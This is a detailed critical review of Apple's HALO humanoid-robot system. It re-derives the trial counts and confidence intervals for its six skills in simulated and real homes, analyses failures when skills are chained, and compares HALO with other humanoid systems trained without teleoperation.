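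### New rooms from the same generator

Simulated trials are good for showing which parts of HALO matter, but they can only include problems that somebody has put into the simulator. Running the robot in real places revealed the trouble with thick carpet, cushions that give way unevenly, and shiny table legs that the stereo camera misreads.

The test rooms are similarly limited because Infinigen made them with the same rules for placing furniture as the training rooms. *LIVIN* (2026), which reconstructs real homes in simulation, argues that such rules and reused objects limit how closely generated rooms match real ones. *IDEAL-Bench* (2026) mentions that Infinigen's default settings sometimes produce oddly elongated rooms and mix small decorations arbitrarily. *RoomCraft* (2025) says that Infinigen often fails to place the requested number of furniture items.

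*LIVIN* and *RoomCraft* propose alternatives to Infinigen, so their teams had a reason to look for faults in it. Raistrick and colleagues, who had the opposite incentive, found that people rated Infinigen's rooms as more realistic than those of four earlier generators. None of the three teams measured how well a humanoid trained in these rooms performs in a real room.

Some evidence suggests that the arrangement of furniture affects transfer. Liu, Qin and Wan (2026), in *SceneBloom*, trained a navigation network in generated houses with realistic layouts and tested it in scans of real ones. It did better than a network trained on an equal number of real scans, but most of the advantage disappeared when they placed the objects in the same rooms at random. In the earlier *ProcTHOR* experiment, training on more generated houses didn't reliably improve success in scans of real buildings, which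 was 10.4% with 100 training houses and 9.7% with 10,000.

HALO's skills are shorter and usually start with the target in view, so they should depend less on the layout of a whole home and more on the space immediately around the target. If Apple's team set up its test episodes with the same program as its training episodes, every chair had a clear path leading to it. The 84% success rate would then not cover a chair pushed in under a dining table or standing behind a pile of toys.

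## What the 360 trials in real places show

The case for HALO depends heavily on how the G1 performed in real rooms. Hu and colleagues tested it in six places that they had neither scanned nor used in training. They tried each of the six skills 10 times in each place, for 60 trials per skill and 360 in all.

The HALO paper gives a rounded success rate for each skill but no counts. Each extra success in 60 trials raises the rate by 1.7 points, so only one count fits each rounded figure. For example, 92% for walking to an object must mean 55 successes, because 54 would be 90% and 56 would be 93%.

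| Skill | Successes | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to an object | 55 of 60 | 92% | 82–96% |
| Sit | 51 of 60 | 85% | 74–92% |
| Pass a half-open door | 56 of 60 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Crouch | 60 of 60 | 100% | 94–100% |
| Crawl | 54 of 60 | 90% | 80–95% |
| Push a box | 53 of 60 | 88% | 78–94% |
| All six | 329 of 360 | 91% | 88–94% |

The intervals assume that the trials are independent. Even if they are, a perfect score in 60 trials is compatible with a true failure rate of about one in 17. The intervals for the five skills other than crouching overlap so much that the ranking of those skills could easily change in a second set of trials.

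A trial counted as a success if the robot completed the task without falling or getting stuck. Apple's team doesn't break down the 31 failures. A breakdown would be useful because a robot that weighs nearly 38 kg is more dangerous when it falls than when it stops short of a chair.

The 360 trials probably didn't test how well HALO interprets free-form requests. Hu and colleagues mention running "the full system with the orchestrator" only for the multi-step tests, and they label their photographs of single-skill runs with the short command given to the motion generator. If the other single-skill trials worked the same way, 91% is how often the two lower layers succeed once someone has chosen the right command.

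### Why six places reveal less than 360 would

The robot sat down successfully in 51 of 60 trials, but that total doesn't show how the nine failures were spread across the places. If it failed once or twice in each place, someone in a seventh home could expect it to succeed about 85% of the time. If all nine failures happened in one place, with a chair that the robot couldn't handle, it would sit almost perfectly in most homes and hardly ever in some.

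The real trials have the same problem as the simulated ones, because ten attempts in one place share the floor, the lighting and probably the chair. But the simulated trials were spread over 100 rooms.

Statisticians measure this overlap with a number called the intraclass correlation, $\rho$. It is 0 if the place makes no difference to the result and 1 if the place decides it completely. With $n$ trials in total and $m$ in each place, the results are worth roughly

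$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m - 1)\rho}$$

independent trials. Here $n$ is 360 and $m$ is 60, so even a small $\rho$ has a large effect. The table below shows what happens to the interval for the 91% average if the true success rate varies between homes. The first column is the standard deviation, roughly how far a typical home is from the average.

| Variation between homes | $\rho$ | Equivalent independent trials | 95% interval |
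|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 360 | 88–94% |
| About 6 points | 0.05 | 91 | 84–96% |
| About 9 points | 0.10 | 52 | 81–96% |

These values of $\rho$ are only illustrations, because nobody can estimate the real one from totals. The published totals are even consistent with all 31 failures happening in one place, in which case the robot would have succeeded in 29 of 60 trials there and in every trial elsewhere. That is unlikely, but the results for each place would show how the failures were distributed.

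Even if the robot had worked well in all six places, the usual 95% confidence interval for the share of homes it can cope with would start at 61%, so it could still fail in nearly four homes in ten. If the team had tested it in 360 homes and it had worked well in all of them, the interval would start at 99%.

### What is missing about the places and the scoring

All of these calculations treat the six places as a random sample of homes, which they almost certainly weren't. Hu and colleagues call them "real-world home environments" but don't list them or explain how they chose them. An "environment" could be a whole house or a single furnished room, and some of the six could be in the same building. The main text refers readers to an appendix for more detail, but the appendix contains only the success criteria and photographs of runs.

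The photographs show some variety. The robot sits on a black armchair, a white armchair, two sofas and a corner sofa, although its training instructions for sitting mentioned only armchairs. It crouches under three desks of different heights and crawls under two tables, one of them outdoors. The outdoor run is encouraging because the simulated rooms were all indoors. But it isn't clear whether these runs were among the 360 trials. If the outdoor one was, at least one of the six "homes" included a patio or something similar.

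The team probably also had to arrange some of the furniture. Each place needed something to crouch under, something lower to crawl under, a box to push and a door standing half open. An ordinary dining table, about 75 centimetres high, suits crawling, but HALO learned to crouch under tables between 1.05 and 1.40 metres high. Few homes have a table that high, though a raised standing desk would do. Bringing a desk and a box is reasonable, but if the same ones went to all six places, the trials of crouching and pushing varied less than the number of places suggests.

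The paper doesn't give starting positions either. The real sitting trials may have begun a few steps in front of the chair, as in training, or from harder positions. If an operator returned the robot to the same mark for each of ten trials, those trials were nearly identical.

Hu and colleagues also don't identify who scored the trials. A simulator can measure exactly how far a box has moved and whether an elbow touched a table, but in a real room somebody has to measure these things or judge them by eye. The scorers were presumably team members, which is normal in robotics, but then people who would like the robot to succeed decide the borderline cases. It would help to know whether the team discarded any trials, for example after a cable came loose, and whether they set the rules for doing so beforehand.

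Earlier work on the hardware may also have biased the results. Apple's team compared versions of the motion tracker in "different homes and outdoor scenes". If some of those homes were among the six test places, the team chose the final version partly by how well it worked there, even though no network had trained there. The 91% would then be slightly too high an estimate for a home the team had never visited.

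金融界 describes the project page as showing the G1 pushing a box, following a person, sitting on a chair, and getting through doors and under tables on request. These demonstrations show that the robot can do each task, but they don't replace a record of its failures. The most useful addition would be a table of 36 counts, one for each skill in each place.

The abstract's claim that HALO transfers to the physical world "without ever seeing a real home during training" needs a small qualification, because it is true only of the corpus that Apple made. The motion generator uses Qwen to process images of each room, and Qwen learned from web-scale text and images, which almost certainly included many real living rooms. HALO therefore isn't evidence that a network can learn what real homes look like from a thousand simulated rooms alone.

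### What "navigation" means here

HALO trained only on walks that start two to four metres from an object already in view. Hu and colleagues list "navigating to named objects" among its skills, and AppleInsider describes the robot as navigating rooms it has never seen before. Most readers associate navigation with finding a way around a building, which this training did not include.

The team doesn't give the distances of the real walks, so they may have been longer. But the software isn't designed to look for something out of sight. The motion generator works from one image at a time, and the orchestrator's eleven subtasks include neither searching nor turning on the spot, though Hu and colleagues suggest adding both in future. If the robot loses sight of a target, the orchestrator is instructed to ask the operator.

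HALO picks the chair out from everything else in its camera's view, but its trials don't test whether it can search a home for one. Spider's Web opens its article by imagining a robot that has to find the right piece of furniture in an unfamiliar flat before it can sit down. If that furniture were in another room, the robot would have to explore, remember where it had already looked and choose which door to try next. Earlier research robots have searched whole homes for named objects.

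The robot could travel farther by following a person, because the person would do the navigating. The project page demonstrates this, but the published results don't include a separate success rate for it. The robot can complete the "go to" skill by walking up to a person who is standing still.

The 91% therefore applies to short movements near visible objects, which is less than "navigation" implies. But sitting on a chair or crawling under a table is hard because the robot has to place its body correctly against furniture it has never touched, not because of the distance. A success rate of 85 to 90% is impressive for a robot that practised only in simulation.

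### Why the real and simulated averages are both 91%

HALO also succeeded in 91% of the simulated trials. The real and simulated rates match partly because differences in individual skills cancel out, so the match doesn't mean that nothing was lost between the simulator and the real world. The table compares the actual failures with the number expected from the simulated success rates for 60 real trials per skill.

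| Skill | Simulated success rate | Expected failures | Actual failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to an object | 98% | 1.2 | 5 |
| Sit | 84% | 9.6 | 9 |
| Pass a half-open door | 91% | 5.4 | 4 |
| Crouch | 95% | 3.0 | 0 |
| Crawl | 84% | 9.6 | 6 |
| Push a box | 93% | 4.2 | 7 |
| All six | 91% | 33.0 | 31 |

The robot did worse in real places at walking to objects and at pushing, and better at crouching and crawling. Its results for sitting and doors barely changed. The largest drop and the largest gain were each about 6 percentage points.

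Most of these gaps could be luck, because with only 60 real trials for each skill, chance alone often moves a success rate by 3 to 5 points. The drop in walking to an object is harder to explain by chance. If the true success rate in real places were 98%, five or more failures would happen less than 1% of the time. But with six skills to compare, the chance of a surprise this large in at least one of them is about 4%, and all five failures could have come from one awkward place. Some real loss is still plausible, because walking to an object depends mostly on the frozen encoder recognising real boxes and chairs, which look different from the 3D models in the training data.

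The comparison also reflects differences between the rooms, in addition to the sim-to-real gap in physics and camera images. Infinigen generated the simulated rooms at random, with up to 80 objects in each, while people chose the real places. If the real rooms were tidier, their easier layout could have made up for harder physics.

The scoring may also have differed. In simulation, a robot that touches the table while crouching or crawling fails the trial, and the simulator detects even light contact. A person watching might miss a shoulder brushing the underside of a desk, or might not count it, since the description of the real trials mentions only falling and getting stuck. More lenient scoring would help explain why crouching and crawling improved most in real places, though this could also be a coincidence.

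For a cleaner test, the team could scan one of the six places after the real trials, rebuild it in MuJoCo and run the same skills from the same starting positions. Scanning after the trials would not undermine the claim that the robot can work in unmapped rooms. Any remaining difference between the simulated and real results would come mostly from the physics, the sensors and errors in the reconstruction.

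Despite these doubts, the trials rule out a collapse in performance on real hardware. The widest interval calculated above for the average of all six skills has a lower end of 81%, which would still be a good result for a two-legged robot with no real-world practice at these tasks. The simulated tests seem to be a fair guide to HALO's overall reliability, at least in places like these six, but they are a weaker guide to which skill will fail most often. Sitting ranked at or near the bottom in both settings, but walking to an object ranked first in simulation and third in real places.

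### No known replication

No independent replication is known as of early December 2026, a month after the paper appeared. The wide press coverage adds no evidence about the success rate. For example, 第一财经 credits its report to another Chinese outlet, 澎湃新闻, and the figures come from Apple's paper.

Repeating all 360 trials would take only about 44 minutes of robot movement if each trial lasted as long as the average training episode for its skill. Most of the effort would go into getting access to homes, setting up the furniture and returning the robot to its starting position. A laboratory would also need a G1 with the same cameras and a Mac mini, and either Apple's trained networks or enough processors to train its own.

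A follow-up experiment wouldn't need 360 trials if it used more homes. If $\rho$ is 0.1, another 360 trials in the original six places would raise the equivalent number of independent trials only from 52 to 56. A much smaller experiment, with two trials of each skill in each of ten new homes, would be equivalent to 57 independent trials on its own.

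## How HALO handles requests with several steps

In the 360 single-skill trials, somebody had probably chosen the right command before the robot moved. People at home will often ask for something that takes several movements, such as getting past a table to reach a chair. The orchestrator breaks such a request into subtasks. Apple's team tested this ability far less than the separate skills, running three sequences ten times each in one real location. 第一财经 reported that the robot completed 70% of these trials on average, but only half of those with the longest sequence.

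### A large model on a small computer

HALO's orchestrator is Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an off-the-shelf model. According to Alibaba Cloud, it has 35 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion at a time. The model is a mixture of experts, which means it contains many small sub-networks and runs only a few of them for each token. It therefore takes up as much memory as a large model but runs at closer to the speed of a small one.

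The Mac mini has 64 GB of memory, and the model would need 70 GB at the usual 16 bits per parameter. The team therefore used a version compressed to 4 bits per parameter, which needs about 17.5 GB and leaves room for the motion generator. This compression rounds the parameters, which usually reduces accuracy slightly, though Hu and colleagues don't measure the effect here. They think the optional cloud model may plan better, but they publish no comparison.

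Qwen's training did not cover HALO's skills, so the team describes them in the prompt, the written instructions that accompany each request. The prompt lists eleven subtasks, with notes on when to use each one and how to tell when it is finished.

| Subtask | Command sent to the motion generator | Finished when |
|---|---|---|
| Go to a chair | "walk to the chair" | The chair is close and in view |
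| Go to a box | "walk to the box" | The box is close and in view |
| Go to a person | "walk to the person" | The person is close and in view |
| Follow a person | "walk to the person" | The operator ends it |
| Sit | "sit down on the chair" | The robot is seated |
| Crouch under an obstacle | "crouch under the table" | The robot is upright on the far side |
| Crawl under an obstacle | "crawl under the desk" | The obstacle is behind the robot |
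| Side-step through a gap | "side-step through the narrow gap" | The robot is through the gap |
| Push a box | "push the box" | The box has visibly moved |
| Stand | None | The robot is upright and still |
| Hold the current pose | None | Whatever the robot was waiting for has arrived |

Standing and holding a pose don't use the motion generator, because ordinary software can plan them from the pose the tracker is already following. Going to a person and following one use the same command. The only difference is that the orchestrator may end a walk to a person on its own, but must keep the robot following until the operator ends the command.

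The motion generator's training also included walking to basketballs and trash bins, but the orchestrator has no subtask for either.

### Free wording in, fixed commands out

A person can use any words that Qwen understands to ask HALO to sit. "Sit down" doesn't name a chair, so the model has to find something suitable to sit on in the camera image. If a request needs no action, Qwen can just reply. Its plans must follow a fixed format that allows only the listed subtasks, so it can't send a command that the robot has no skill for, such as "climb the stairs".

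The fixed format also discards detail, because no subtask has a place for a colour or a position. If someone says "sit on the red chair by the window", the motion generator receives "walk to the chair" and then "sit down on the chair". If two chairs are in view, the command doesn't specify which one the person meant.

This wastes one of the model's strengths. Alibaba Cloud reports that it scores 92.0 on RefCOCO, a test of locating objects in pictures from descriptions. The orchestrator may well be able to identify the red chair, but it has no way to pass that on. Keeping the commands simple makes sense because the generator trained on only ten instructions and might handle a more detailed one badly. But "free-form language" in HALO mostly means that users can phrase a request however they like, within a short list of possible actions.

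Choosing between crouching and crawling also looks harder than the prompt suggests. In the prompt, crouching is the default way to get under a table, and crawling is reserved for obstacles too low to crouch under, with no height given. Most tables in a home are too low for the crouch that HALO practised, so the default is usually wrong. The orchestrator has to detect this from a colour image, because only the motion tracker receives the depth image.

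### Crouching under a table, then sitting down

Hu and colleagues give the example request "Crouch under the table, then sit on the chair." The orchestrator receives it with the latest image from the head camera and writes a plan of up to eight steps. Here the plan has three steps: crouch under the table, go to the chair, and sit. The orchestrator adds the second step, which the person didn't mention, because it is instructed to go to a chair before sitting on it. It also sends the operator a one-sentence reply, and is instructed not to report results it hasn't observed.

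The motion generator then receives "crouch under the table" and starts producing motion plans. While the robot moves, the orchestrator checks on it, starting each check as soon as the last one ends. A check takes about 1.5 seconds when the two models share the Mac's processor, so about six fit into an average crouch. The prompt for each check includes the current image, the list of steps with their status, the height of the robot's pelvis, and the direction the robot is facing. The rest of the prompt is always the same, so the Mac processes it once and keeps the result.

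At each check, the orchestrator can take one of six actions:

- mark the current step as complete and start the next one
- retry a step that stopped early
- insert another subtask, if something blocks the way
- rewrite the whole plan
- ask the operator a question
- finish the task

It can also leave the robot alone, as the rules require for most of the crouch. The rules allow it to complete a step only once the robot has stopped in a stable pose. The pelvis height helps it check the pose. In the published example, a height of 0.78 metres during the walk to the chair shows that the robot is upright again.

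During the walk, the prompt also includes the next step, sitting, and an instruction for the orchestrator to move on if the chair is already close and in view. The generator then receives "sit down on the chair". The chair leaves the image as the robot turns its back to it, so the orchestrator judges the last step mainly from the robot's lowered pelvis and the view across the room.

Each check uses only one image. The written plan records which steps are complete, but the orchestrator can't access earlier images, so it can't look up where the chair was before the robot went under the table.

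### Three sequences in 50 simulated rooms and one real place

Apple's team tested the full system, including the orchestrator, on three sequences of subtasks. The team ran each sequence 10 times in each of 50 simulated rooms and 10 times in one real place, for 1,500 simulated trials and 30 real ones. A trial counted as a success only if the robot completed every subtask in order.

If the steps didn't affect one another, the success rate of a sequence would be the product of the rates for its skills. For the longest sequence on the real robot, that gives

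$$1.00 \times 0.917 \times 0.883 \approx 0.81$$

The table compares this kind of estimate with the results.

| Sequence | Simulated, expected | Simulated, observed | Real, expected | Real, observed | 95% interval, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a door, then go to an object | 89% | 71% | 86% | 100% | 72–100% |
| Crouch, then sit | 80% | 73% | 85% | 60% | 31–83% |
| Crouch, go to a box, then push it | 87% | 64% | 81% | 50% | 24–76% |
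| Average | 85% | 69% | 84% | 70% | 52–83% |

The estimate for crouching and then sitting doesn't include the separate walk in the worked example. Including it would lower the expected rate only slightly, to about 78% in both settings.

In simulation, HALO completed every sequence less often than the success rates of the individual steps would predict. Each rate comes from 500 trials. For the two sequences that include walking to an object, the gap is at least 2.5 standard errors even if each room counts as a single trial. The gap for crouching and sitting is less certain, because it is about 3 standard errors if all the trials are independent but less than 1 if each room counts as a single trial.

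These shortfalls are a little worse than they look, because the orchestrator can retry a step. A robot that stops short of a box can try again, which it probably couldn't do in the single-skill trials. If retries work, a sequence's success rate could in principle be higher than the product of its skills' success rates.

The real-world results are much less conclusive than the simulated ones. The robot completed the longest sequence in five of ten trials, giving an interval of 24 to 76%, so it might usually fail or it might match the simulated 64%. If the true rate were 81%, five or fewer successes would happen about 3% of the time, which is some evidence that the true rate is lower, as it was in simulation. But all ten trials took place in one location, so they may provide less evidence than ten independent trials would.

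The perfect score for the door sequence needs the same caution. It is 29 points higher than the score in simulation, where the doors stood in many different positions. If the target in the real-world test was straight ahead of the robot as it came through the door, the ten trials would mostly have repeated one easy case.

The averages of 69% and 70% nearly match only by luck, because the real robot did much better than the simulated one at the door sequence and 13 to 14 points worse at the other two.

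Hu and colleagues conclude that the orchestrator breaks requests down reliably for sequences of this length, but they don't report how many of its plans were correct or give the wording of the test requests. If the requests resembled their example, the person had already named the main steps in the right order. A harder test would be to say only "sit on the chair" with a table in the way, so that the orchestrator had to plan the crouch itself. Hu and colleagues describe this case as a reason for having an orchestrator, but they publish no success rate for it.

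### The next target is out of view

Most of the failures the team traced happened during the transition between steps. In three of the five failed real trials of the longest sequence, the robot finished crouching with its head turned away from the box. It never brought the box into view, and other objects distracted it. In two of the four failed trials of crouching and sitting, the robot came out from under the table facing to one side and tried to sit on a sofa to its right instead of the chair.

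The design of the two upper layers helps explain this. The orchestrator may mark a crouch as complete once the robot is upright on the far side of the table, whichever way it is facing. The generator then receives "walk to the box" and starts planning from an image with no box in it, although every walk in its training data began with the target in view. It produces about four new plans before the orchestrator finishes its next check, and by then the robot may be walking towards something else.

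The sofa failures also show a drawback of the fixed commands. The team's photographs of successful sitting include sofas, so the generator evidently treats a sofa as something to sit on. When the chair is out of view and a sofa is in view, sitting on the sofa is a reasonable response to "sit down on the chair". Only the orchestrator had the original request, and the fixed commands gave it no way to pass on where the chair was.

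Small errors in direction can probably build up during a crouch, too. Each motion plan starts from the robot's current position and heading, so if the robot has turned 10 degrees too far, the next plan continues from there. The generator can steer by the table until the table passes out of view.

The team gives more detail for the simulated door sequence. The robot got through the door in 85% of trials, and when it did, it reached the object 83% of the time:

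$$0.85 \times 0.83 \approx 0.71$$

When walking to an object was the whole task, the robot succeeded 98% of the time. The team attributes the drop to the robot's angle as it leaves the doorway. That angle varies with the door's position and can put the target outside the camera's view.

This doesn't explain the whole shortfall, because a target that is out of view after the door can't have caused the robot to fail at the door. Of the 500 trials, about 75 failed at the door and 72 on the walk, compared with about 45 and 9 expected from the single-skill rates. The walk therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the extra failures, and the door for the rest. Perhaps these 50 rooms had more awkward doors than the rooms in the single-skill tests, or the orchestrator sometimes ended the step too early.

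In the real trials, the team traced five of the nine failures to a target that was out of view. If the robot had completed those five, it would have succeeded in 26 of 30 trials, close to the 25 expected from its success rates on single skills. With so few trials, the agreement could be a coincidence, but it fits the team's view that out-of-view targets cause most of the shortfall.

### The same problem in other robots

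Robots that combine separately trained skills often have trouble at these transitions. In *Humanoid Hanoi* (2026), a simulated humanoid repeatedly picked up, carried and stacked boxes, and it also succeeded less often on long tasks than on the separate skills. A box placed slightly out of position makes the next pick-up harder.

The loss from chaining skills can be far larger than HALO's. *Diagnosing and Recovering from Observation-Space Shift at Long-Horizon Skill Seams* (2026) examines robot-arm tasks made up of three skills. The skills succeeded 79% of the time on average when each began from its usual starting state, so about 49% of the sequences should have worked, but only 7.6% did. Moving the arm back to its usual starting pose helped little. Most of the recovery came from restoring the surroundings, such as by closing a drawer that an earlier skill had left open.

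HALO's failures seem to come from changes in the robot's own position and heading rather than changes to the room. Crouching and walking leave the room as it was, and in the longest sequence the only skill that moves an object comes last. A change in position or heading should be easier to correct than a rearranged room, but that advantage would shrink if HALO learned to open drawers or carry things.

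Longer requests would also give the robot more chances to fail. A success rate of 64% over three steps works out to about 86% per step. At that rate, the robot would complete an eight-step plan about 30% of the time. Even if each step succeeded 91% of the time, the average for single skills, it would complete the plan only 47% of the time.

### Turning round to look

Hu and colleagues suggest adding searching and turning in place, but the current orchestrator can't supply either. Retrying "walk to the box" gives the generator the same command with the same kind of image, and rewriting the plan only rearranges the same subtasks. A larger model in the cloud would be limited to those subtasks too.

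The orchestrator can ask the operator for help, but the operator has no command to turn the robot either. A person could perhaps stand beside the box, within the robot's view, and have the robot walk to them first. That might work in a demonstration, but the robot is supposed to carry out the request by itself.

Turning in place probably wouldn't be hard to add. Every sitting episode already includes a half turn, and the motion tracker learned from those episodes. The software could send the tracker a stored turning movement, much as it now sends a standing pose, without involving the generator. Looking for the box would be slower, because the robot would have to turn a little, stop and look. In the training data, the turn before sitting takes about 1.7 seconds, barely longer than one check by the orchestrator, so a robot that turned continuously at that speed could turn past the box before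 the orchestrator reacted.

Lenovo researchers built a search of this kind for a legged robot with an arm. In *ThinkLocoManip* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the robot turns 45 degrees clockwise and looks again whenever it can't find its target, until it succeeds or reaches a limit on attempts. HALO's camera has a 120-degree view, so three 90-degree turns would be enough to see all the way round. If each check took 1.5 seconds, looking would add about five seconds, plus the time spent turning. Chen and colleagues report success in 77% of long tasks, compared with 37.1% for the best system that fixed its plan in advance. The two systems also differ in other ways, so the result doesn't show how much searching contributes.

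*Being-0* (Yuan, Bai and colleagues, 2025), a humanoid project with layers similar to HALO's, offers more direct evidence on how a robot's position after one step affects the next. Its robot has a movable neck, so it can look to the side without moving its feet, whereas HALO's camera sits on a rigid mount. A vision-language model on the robot starts a search when the target is out of view, and also corrects the robot's approach so that it arrives facing the right way. *Being-0* tested five tasks in which the robot walked somewhere and then used its hands, with five trials of each. The hand movements succeeded in 19 of 25 trials with the correction and 11 of 25 without it. The benefit was largest where position mattered most, as in putting a cup on the small tray of a coffee machine, which the robot did in three of five trials with the correction and none without it. The samples are tiny,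 but they support the idea that a robot should check its position before starting the next skill.

Another approach is to train the robot from the positions it ends up in. During training, *Humanoid Horizon* (2026) starts each stage of a long task from the state in which the previous stage ended. Apple's pipeline could similarly generate walks that begin where a crouch ended, including some in which the robot starts facing away from the target.

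On its own, this might not work well for HALO, because a single image doesn't show whether to turn left or right when the target is out of view. The generator doesn't retain earlier images, so it could start turning left and then switch to the right. Training it on examples in which the robot always turns the same way would prevent this, but some turns would be longer than necessary. The orchestrator could also help by storing the robot's heading from when the target was last in view, since it already receives the heading at every check.

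Apple's team could test any of these changes in simulation before trying them on the robot. If turning to look raised the success rate of the walk after the door from 83% back to 98%, the whole sequence would succeed about 83% of the time instead of 71%. The door itself would account for the remaining gap to the expected 89%.

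## How HALO compares with other humanoids trained without remote control

HALO is one of several recent systems that teach a humanoid tasks without using recordings of a person steering the robot. Most use the Unitree G1 robot. They differ mainly in where their training examples come from, which also limits what each system can do.

### Where the training examples come from

The system most like HALO is VLK, short for "vision-language-kinematics". Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned a lab and an apartment with an iPhone, rearranging the furniture between scans to get four layouts of each place, and turned the scans into photorealistic 3D models. As in HALO's pipeline, a generative model then produced whole-body movements, and a simulator rendered what the robot's camera would see.

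*FetchMan* (Rayyan, Li and colleagues, 2026) used about 150,000 computer-generated scenes to teach a G1 with a gripper to walk up to a bowl and pick it up. In each scene, a scripted controller that knew the bowl's exact position performed the task, and a network learned to copy it from camera images. The team then improved the network with reinforcement learning, rewarding it only for a successful pick-up. *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer* (Xue, He and colleagues, 2025) also used reinforcement learning, training a robot called DoorMan on simulated doors with different sizes, handles, hinges and latches to open a door and walk through it.

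HALO's pipeline can't produce grasping movements. *GRAIL* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes hand movements from generated video. The team places a digital person with the robot's proportions next to a 3D object and renders one picture, which a commercial video generator turns into a short clip of the person using the object. Other software then reconstructs the body, hands and object in 3D. This is easier than with ordinary video because the team already knows the camera's position and the size of everything in the scene.

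*ZeroWBC* (2026) uses recordings of people doing the tasks with a camera on their chest and a motion-capture system tracking their bodies. One person recorded about 300 examples of moving a box in two hours, while two people operating a robot remotely needed eight hours to record about 100. Recording people directly therefore produced about 24 times as many examples per hour of human work, although someone still has to perform the task for each example.

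*DreamVLA* (Park, Rasyad and colleagues, 2026) appeared in the same month as HALO. It used generated human movements to guide reinforcement learning and was tested only in simulation. The last system, TANGO, comes from a 2026 workshop paper on walking through clutter. Its row in the table below relies on the description by Hu and colleagues, who give no success rate for it.

| System | Training data | What the robot did | Real trials | New places? | Success rate |
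|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HALO | Generated rooms and movements | Six skills, none involving grasping | 360 in 6 places | Yes | 91% |
| VLK | Scans of a lab and an apartment | Walk to objects, turn round, lift and put down boxes | 240 in 2 places | No, but with furniture moved | 82.5% |
| FetchMan | 150,000 generated scenes | Walk to a bowl and pick it up | 30 | Yes | 73% |
| DoorMan | Generated doors | Open a door and walk through | Three kinds of door | Yes | 83% |
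| GRAIL | 3D models and generated video | Pick up objects | 100 | Probably | 82% |
| ZeroWBC | First-person video and motion capture of people | Avoid obstacles, kick a ball, sit, move a box, walk to a chair | 300 | New layouts | 81% |
| TANGO | 578 training environments | Walk through clutter | 45 in 3 places | Yes | – |
| DreamVLA | Generated human movements and reinforcement learning | Pick up objects, open a drawer, press a button | None | No | 18–69% in simulation |

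The averages for VLK, GRAIL and ZeroWBC combine their published results for each task or object. GRAIL's robot also climbed stairs, with a reported success rate of 90%, but Xie and colleagues don't give the number of trials alongside that figure.

VLK's detailed results list 240 real trials, 20 of each of six tasks in each of two places, rather than the 120 that Wang and colleagues report and Hu and colleagues repeat. Success can vary considerably between places. The robot put a box on a raised surface in 15 of 20 trials in the apartment but only 8 of 20 in the lab. Simulation showed a gap in the same direction, 72% against 57%. A difference like this would not be visible in HALO's published totals.

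"Without teleoperation" also means slightly different things in these projects. DreamVLA starts from GR00T, an Nvidia model that had already learned from robot demonstrations, so Park and colleagues claim only that their four tasks needed no new teleoperation. VLK starts from π0.5, another model built for controlling robots. HALO starts from a general vision-language model, so it is clearer evidence that simulation alone can teach a robot to move in response to what it sees.

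HALO's data take much more computing time to produce than FetchMan's, however. Rayyan and colleagues produced about 650 hours of robot experience for FetchMan in roughly 40 processor-hours, or under four minutes per hour of data. HALO needed about 40 processor-hours for each hour. The comparison is rough because the processors differ and FetchMan used an existing collection of scenes. But FetchMan's scripted controller also needs much less computation than HALO's diffusion model, which generates many candidate movements. GRAIL takes even longer than HALO, at about 14 minutes for a five-second movement, or 168 processor-hours per hour of data.

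### Scanning one home or generating many rooms

VLK's method is attractive for a robot that will work in one particular home, because the training images show that home's own walls, furniture and floor. Hu and colleagues accept that scanning is highly effective when the team knows where the robot will work, and cite earlier research in which scanning often beat training on a wider range of unrelated rooms.

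The VLK team has to repeat much of its work for each home. For each place, the team scanned four layouts, drew boxes around the furniture by hand and marked the parts of the floor where the robot could walk. Generating and rendering 48,000 movements then took about 590 processor-hours. HALO's main corpus took 12,000 processor-hours, but Apple only had to make it once. If every processor-hour cost the same, generating rooms would become cheaper after about 20 homes. The real number is probably higher, because VLK used cheaper processors than Apple's H100s.

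It's hard to tell from the results how much a scan improves reliability. VLK's robot walked to the right object in 39 of 40 trials and HALO's in 55 of 60, a gap that chance could easily produce. A manufacturer could also combine the two methods by training a robot on generated rooms and then adding examples from a scan of the buyer's home, since HALO's program only needs a map of free floor space to place a movement in a room.

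More data of the same kind may not help either system much. FetchMan's simulated success rate rose from 40% to 67% as the number of demonstrations grew from 5,000 to 50,000, then stayed at 67% with 150,000. Almost every demonstration had its own scene, so the experiment can't separate the effect of adding scenes from the effect of adding demonstrations. Still, the plateau looks a lot like HALO's small gain between 100 and 1,000 rooms.

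Rayyan and colleagues blame the scripted demonstrations. The script switches from walking to reaching once it calculates that the robot is close enough, but the network has to estimate that moment from camera images and joint readings. The robot often reached for the bowl too early. Reinforcement learning fixed much of this and raised success in simulation to 83%. On the real robot, success rose from 17 of 30 trials to 22 of 30. That difference is only 1.4 standard errors, so the simulated result is the stronger evidence.

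DreamVLA offers similar evidence. A network trained on 800 successful demonstrations never picked up an object in 100 simulated trials. Another network was also trained on 800 examples, but most of them began partway through one of the network's own failed attempts and showed an expert recovering from there. It succeeded in 54% of trials.

HALO's motion tracker gets this sort of practice, but its motion generator learns only by copying finished episodes. The generator does have one advantage over FetchMan's network, which is that the frames copied from the previous plan help indicate which part of the task the robot is in. Even so, training the generator by trial and error might improve HALO more than adding another thousand rooms would.

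### One network or separate layers

DoorMan comes closest to a single network that turns pixels into joint commands. It processes the camera image and joint readings together and has a memory of earlier inputs. But even DoorMan has two layers, because a pretrained controller underneath handles walking.

Because the final stage of training mainly rewards getting through the door, the network can discover useful behaviour that nobody demonstrated. Xue and colleagues saw their robot adjust its position to keep the part of the door it was working on in view. HALO's robot doesn't do this, which probably contributed to the failures in which it came out from under a table facing away from the box. Neither its generator nor its tracker gets a reward for ending a crouch in a good position for the next step.

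The robot trained with DoorMan's method can only open doors, and it doesn't take instructions in language. Its training needed rewards for each stage of the task. In HALO, one generator and one tracker handle all six skills, and Apple can replace the orchestrator without retraining either of them.

FetchMan's split between a network and lower-level controllers limits how the robot can move. The network sends the controllers a walking speed, a body height and joint positions for the waist and one arm. It has only 15 numbers to learn, but it can't change how the legs move. Rayyan and colleagues note that the robot can't widen its stance to reach further or brace itself against a heavy object. Crawling would also be impossible, because the 15 numbers can't describe it. HALO's plans specify every joint, so the same interface works for sitting and crawling.

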